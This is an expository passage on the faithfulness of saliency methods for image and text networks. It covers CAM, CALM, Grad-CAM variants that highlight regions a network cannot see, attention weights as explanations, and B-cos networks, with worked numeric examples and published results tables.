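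Class activation mapping (CAM) starts with numbers the network uses to predict, but then changes them. Suppose the final grid for "dog" has four positions with the values 4, 2, −1 and −1. The network averages these values to get the logit, 1. CAM sets the negative values to zero and divides by the largest, which gives 1, 0.5, 0 and 0. The network never computes this second list, which no longer shows that two positions lowered the logit.

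Kim and colleagues add that CAM has the same problem with softmax as other explanations of logits. Adding 2 to every position for every class changes the "dog" map to 1, 0.67, 0.17 and 0.17 but leaves the probabilities unchanged. Subtracting the smallest value before rescaling would fix this problem but not the others.

Their alternative, CALM, changes the last layers of the network so that the map is a step in the prediction. For each position z, the network computes how likely it is that the decisive cue is there, p(z|x), and how likely each class is given a cue there, p(y|x, z). It then multiplies the two and adds up the products:

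p(y|x) = Σ p(z|x)·p(y|x, z)

The terms of this sum are the saliency map. Suppose there are two positions, with cue probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, and the probabilities of "dog" are 0.9 and 0.2. The map is then (0.675, 0.05), and its entries add up to exactly 0.725, the predicted probability of "dog".

Nobody labels the cue's position, so the network has to learn it. One version of CALM trains the network to maximise the probability of the correct class, summed over all positions. The other uses expectation-maximisation, which turns the network's current estimate of where the cue lies into a training target for each position.

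To test the maps, Kim and colleagues used 191 pairs of bird species that differ in at most three body parts. They subtracted the map for one species from the map for the other and measured how well the difference picked out those parts. The score is average precision, and higher is better:

| Method | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 13.9 |
| Integrated Gradients | 15.7 |
| SmoothGrad | 16.5 |
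| VarGrad | 21.4 |
| CALM, simple training | 27.3 |
| CAM | 29.6 |
| CALM, expectation-maximisation | 34.3 |

Both versions of CALM use their maps to predict, but only one beat CAM. How the network learned the cues' positions therefore mattered at least as much as whether the map was part of the prediction. The test also assumes that a network tells two species apart by the parts that bird experts list, which may not be true.

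The better version of CALM lowered accuracy on ImageNet from 74.5% to 70.4%, but raised it on the birds from 70.6% to 71.8%. It also makes only the last layers transparent. Each position in the final grid of a ResNet-50 draws on a large part of the image, so a cue at that position was not necessarily in the pixels beneath it when the map is laid over the photograph.

### Maps that highlight what the network cannot see

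Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, showed that a map of activations can be badly wrong. They started with a theorem about Grad-CAM on a network with one convolutional layer with ReLUs, a max-pooling step and one linear layer that produces the logit. All the weights are random, except that the linear layer's weights for the lower half of the image are zero. The lower half therefore cannot affect the output, apart from a little overlap at the border.

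The theorem gives a minimum for the average Grad-CAM score at any position, over many random draws of the weights:

average score ≥ ((V − 20)/√V) · √(h′w′/(16π)) · (τ²/(hw)) · ‖m‖

Here V is the number of filters, h by w and h′ by w′ are the sizes of the activation maps before and after pooling, τ is the standard deviation of the random weights, and ‖m‖ is the overall brightness of the image patch at that position. With more than 20 filters, the minimum is positive wherever the patch is not completely black, including in the half of the image that the network cannot see.

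The theorem is a modest result. With random weights, the sum at each position is as likely to be negative as positive. Grad-CAM replaces negative sums with zero, so the average score is positive even though many individual scores are zero. But the correct score in the lower half is always zero, and Grad-CAM treats both halves the same way.

The experiment is stronger evidence because it used a trained network. Taimeskhanov and colleagues cut the connections from the lower nine of the 14 rows in VGG-16's last activation maps, so the bottom 54 of an image's 224 pixel rows could not influence any prediction. The network still classified 66.5% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 71.5% for the same design without the cut.

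They then made 200 test images with one animal in the visible part and another of the same species in the dead zone. Half were spliced from ImageNet photographs and half came from an image generator. For each map, they took the square root of the sum of squared scores in the dead zone and divided it by the same quantity for the whole map. A perfect map would get 0%, and a uniform map would get about 49%.

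| Method | Uses gradients | Spliced photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Yes | 22.7% | 21.6% |
| Grad-CAM++ | Yes | 28.8% | 28.5% |
| Score-CAM | No | 19.9% | 18.5% |
| Ablation-CAM | No | 21.0% | 20.8% |
| Eigen-CAM | No | 51.7% | 55.8% |
| HiResCAM | Yes | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Avoiding gradients did not solve the problem. Score-CAM was only slightly better than Grad-CAM, and Eigen-CAM was slightly worse than a uniform map. Rao and colleagues had found the same fault with their disconnected photographs. The cause is again that these methods give each channel a single weight for the whole image. HiResCAM instead multiplies each activation by the gradient at the same position. The gradient is zero wherever the connection is cut, so multiplying by it kept HiResCAM's maps out of the dead zone.

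HiResCAM has a different fault. Its maps are blank over the lower 61% of the image, although the dead zone covers only the lower 24%. This happens because units in the upper five rows of the last layer also depend on pixels further down, but enlarging the small grid doesn't account for that. So more than a third of the image could affect the prediction but could never receive a score. The gradient with respect to the pixels avoids both faults because it is zero for every pixel in the dead zone and can be nonzero everywhere else.

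The main weakness of explanations built from the forward pass is that a network can compute a value without using it to produce the output. In the cut network, for example, the convolutional layers still compute strong activations for the animal in the dead zone, but the later layers don't use them. SMOE Scale uses only activations, so it would highlight that animal. The gradient is one way to find out whether a value could have contributed to the output.

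### Attention weights

Attention weights are a harder case for defenders of gradients, because the network uses them in every prediction. An attention layer takes a weighted average of one vector per word, and the weights add up to one, so a reader could easily take a weight of 0.9 to mean that the word accounts for 90% of the result.

A word with a larger weight can contribute less to the logit than a word with a smaller one. Suppose two words have weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and their unweighted vectors would add 0.2 and 5 to the logit. The first word then contributes 0.9·0.2 = 0.18 and the second contributes 0.1·5 = 0.5, so the first contributes about a third as much despite having nine times the weight.

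Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested attention weights in recurrent networks, which read a text word by word. The weights often agreed poorly with gradient-based scores and with the effect of leaving a word out. Jain and Wallace could also replace the weights for a given text with very different ones while barely changing the prediction. This can happen, for example, when two words have identical vectors, because the weights (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) then give the same output.

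Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They pointed out that Jain and Wallace had made up the alternative weights separately for each text, so no trained model had produced them. A second possible set of weights also does not make the first a false account of what the model did. They then trained whole models to predict like the originals while using different attention weights. When they put each set of weights into a simpler network that read each word separately, the network predicted better with the original weights. On some data sets, however, giving every word equal weight hardly reduced accuracy, so attention could not have explained much there.

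The reply is convincing about the made-up weights, but it does not show that attention weights measure how much each word contributes to the prediction. Jain and Wallace's comparison with gradients is weak evidence against attention for anyone who doubts that gradients are faithful, but their comparison with leaving words out does not depend on gradients.

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, asked what people wanted attention weights for. They found that the goal was often to learn which input words mattered most to a prediction, and that the intended user was usually a model developer. For that purpose they recommended saliency methods and saw no compelling reason to use attention, despite the convenience of having one number per word. Their position paper presents an argument about goals and does not include a new test of faithfulness.

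Their argument is stronger for deep transformers, where the attention weights in later layers apply to vectors that already mix information from many words or image patches. Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*, point out that it is then unclear whether a vector still represents its original position. Attention weights also leave out what the other layers do. So a number can be part of the forward pass and essential to the output but still be a poor measure of what the input contributed.

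### Networks with readable effective weights

B-cos networks are the most thorough attempt to build explanations from the forward pass. The effective weights W(x) of an ordinary ReLU network are exact, but people can rarely interpret them. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, changed the network so that training would make its effective weights resemble the patterns it detects.

An ordinary unit multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the products. A B-cos unit also multiplies the result by a power of the cosine of the angle between the input x and the weights w, where w has length 1:

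output = (w·x) · |cos(x, w)|^(B − 1)

The cosine is 1 if x and w point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. With B = 1 the unit is an ordinary linear one. With B = 2, the usual choice, the unit responds much less to inputs that do not match its weights. For the input (2, 1):

| Unit's weights | Linear output, w·x | Cosine | Output with B = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.89, 0.45) | 2.24 | 1 | 2.24 |
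| (0.6, 0.8) | 2 | 0.89 | 1.79 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

A unit reaches its largest possible output, the length of the input, only when its weights align with the input. Training rewards large logits for the correct class, so it pushes the weights to align with patterns typical of that class.

The networks have no biases, and each layer multiplies its input by weights that depend on that input. Multiplying the layers' weights together gives a single set of weights W(x), and the logit is exactly W(x)·x. The map shows either W(x) or each of its weights multiplied by the corresponding pixel value.

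The networks also encode each colour value r together with 1 − r. Black pixels then have non-zero values, so they can receive credit, which Gradient × Input never gives them in the usual encoding. The encoding also allows W(x) to be displayed in colour.

### The backward pass in B-cos explanations

Böhle and colleagues describe their B-cos explanations as based on backpropagation and note that they require a single forward and backward pass. Someone who rejects gradient maps because prediction needs no backward pass would also have to reject B-cos explanations.

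However, this backward pass has to treat the cosine factor in each unit as a constant, so it does not compute the ordinary gradient, which also includes the effect of a small change in the input on the cosine. For the unit with weights (0.6, 0.8), the effective weights are 0.89·(0.6, 0.8) = (0.54, 0.72), while the gradient is (0.36, 1.07).

| Scores for this unit at (2, 1) | x1 | x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
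| Effective weights times input | 1.07 | 0.72 | 1.79 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.72 | 1.07 | 1.79 |
| Occlusion | 1.15 | 1.07 | 2.22 |

Both the effective weights and the gradient give scores that add up to the output of 1.79, but they rank the two pixels differently. The forward pass does not determine which ranking is right, because the cosine depends on both pixels. We get the B-cos explanation only if we choose to hold the cosine fixed.

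Böhle and colleagues made more decisions of this kind when they extended the method to transformers in 2023. They held the attention weights and the standard deviations in normalisation layers constant, as Mehri and colleagues later did. The map therefore includes the contribution of the content that the network averaged, but not of the computation that set the attention weights. They also removed the learned biases. Transformers add a learned vector to each image patch to mark its position. This vector contributes to the logit but does not appear in the map, so the scores for these models no longer add up exactly to the logit.

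In 2026, Groß and colleagues extended the approach, including the backward pass, to graph neural networks, which process linked items such as the atoms in a molecule.

### Accuracy and localisation

The 2022 networks lost little accuracy on ImageNet:

| Network | Ordinary version | B-cos version |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 69.0% | 69.6% |
| ResNet-34 | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4% | 73.3% |
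| Inception v3 | 77.3% | 75.4% |

Longer training brought the DenseNet-121 up to 74.4%, level with the original. The extra calculations made training and prediction up to 60% slower.

Böhle and colleagues tested the maps with the grid pointing game, using 500 grids of nine photographs from different classes, on which a uniform map would score 11%. The B-cos explanations came close to a perfect score and beat every other method tested on the same B-cos networks, including the plain gradient, Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM, LIME and RISE.

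This comparison is the best evidence in this section for explanations that use values from the forward pass. With the same network and images, holding the cosines fixed gave better maps than differentiating them. But training had shaped those effective weights to match the patterns of each class, so we should not expect the same advantage in an ordinary network.

On small photographs from CIFAR-10, the localisation score of B-cos networks rose as the researchers increased B from 1 to 2.5, while accuracy fell from 93.5% to 92.4%. None of these networks had biases, so W(x)·x gave the exact logit at every value of B. The score therefore rose because the networks' effective weights became more concentrated on the right photograph, not because the maps described the arithmetic more accurately.

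### Converting an existing network

Training a large network from scratch just to make it readable can cost millions of dollars. Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *B-cosification*, therefore converted networks that others had already trained. An ordinary network is already a B-cos network with B = 1 and some biases, so the conversion takes only a few steps:

1. Add the three extra colour channels. The old weights are halved and copied with the opposite sign, so the output stays the same.
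2. Keep the ReLUs and the original lengths of the weight vectors.
3. Set B to 2 and all biases to zero, which does change the output.
4. Train the network further to recover its accuracy.

| Network | Original | B-cos, trained from scratch | Converted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.8% | 68.7% | 71.5% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 76.1% | 75.9% | 76.5% |
| ResNet-50, longer training | 80.9% | 75.9% | 77.3% |
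| DenseNet-121 | 74.4% | 73.6% | 76.3% |
| Vision transformer, base size | 75.3% | 74.4% | 75.3% |

On average, the converted networks reached the accuracy of B-cos networks trained from scratch in about a fifth of the time. Several were more accurate than the original networks, though some of the gain may have come from the additional training. The ResNet-50 that had already been trained for longer lost 3.6 points of accuracy.

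For the ResNet-18, the localisation score rose from 21.4% to 87.6%. When Arya and colleagues kept the biases, the score reached 47.2%, so much of the improvement came from removing them.

They also converted CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a piece of text. Explaining the model's overall match score gave better maps than Grad-CAM did for the original CLIP. But the sharpest maps came from explaining a different score, which gave extra weight to the parts of the image that best matched the text. Those maps may be useful for locating objects in a photograph, but they don't explain CLIP's own output, because CLIP doesn't use that score to compare images with text.

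Like adversarial training, conversion produces a different network, so the resulting explanations cannot explain the original. A hospital that already uses an ordinary ResNet-50 would have to switch to the converted version for the explanations to apply.

### The meaning of "faithful by design"

Arya and colleagues describe B-cos explanations as "faithful by design". The design guarantees that the scores add up to the logit and come from the weights the network effectively applied to the input. This is an advantage over Guided Backprop, whose numbers describe an altered network, and over Grad-CAM, which can highlight areas that the network ignores.

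But Gradient × Input on a ReLU network without biases is faithful by design in the same sense as a B-cos explanation. B-cos training also makes explanations more readable, which is valuable but separate from faithfulness.

The guarantee also does not cover the effect of removing a feature. In the unit above, x2 has a B-cos score of 0.72, but setting it to zero lowers the output by 1.07. Removing a feature changes the cosine, which the explanation holds fixed.

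The design also does not ensure that the network relies on sensible features. Böhle and colleagues found units in their DenseNet-121 that responded to watermarks, which appeared far more often in some classes than others. The explanations were useful here because they revealed a cue that the researchers had not planted and that most people would not have expected the network to use.
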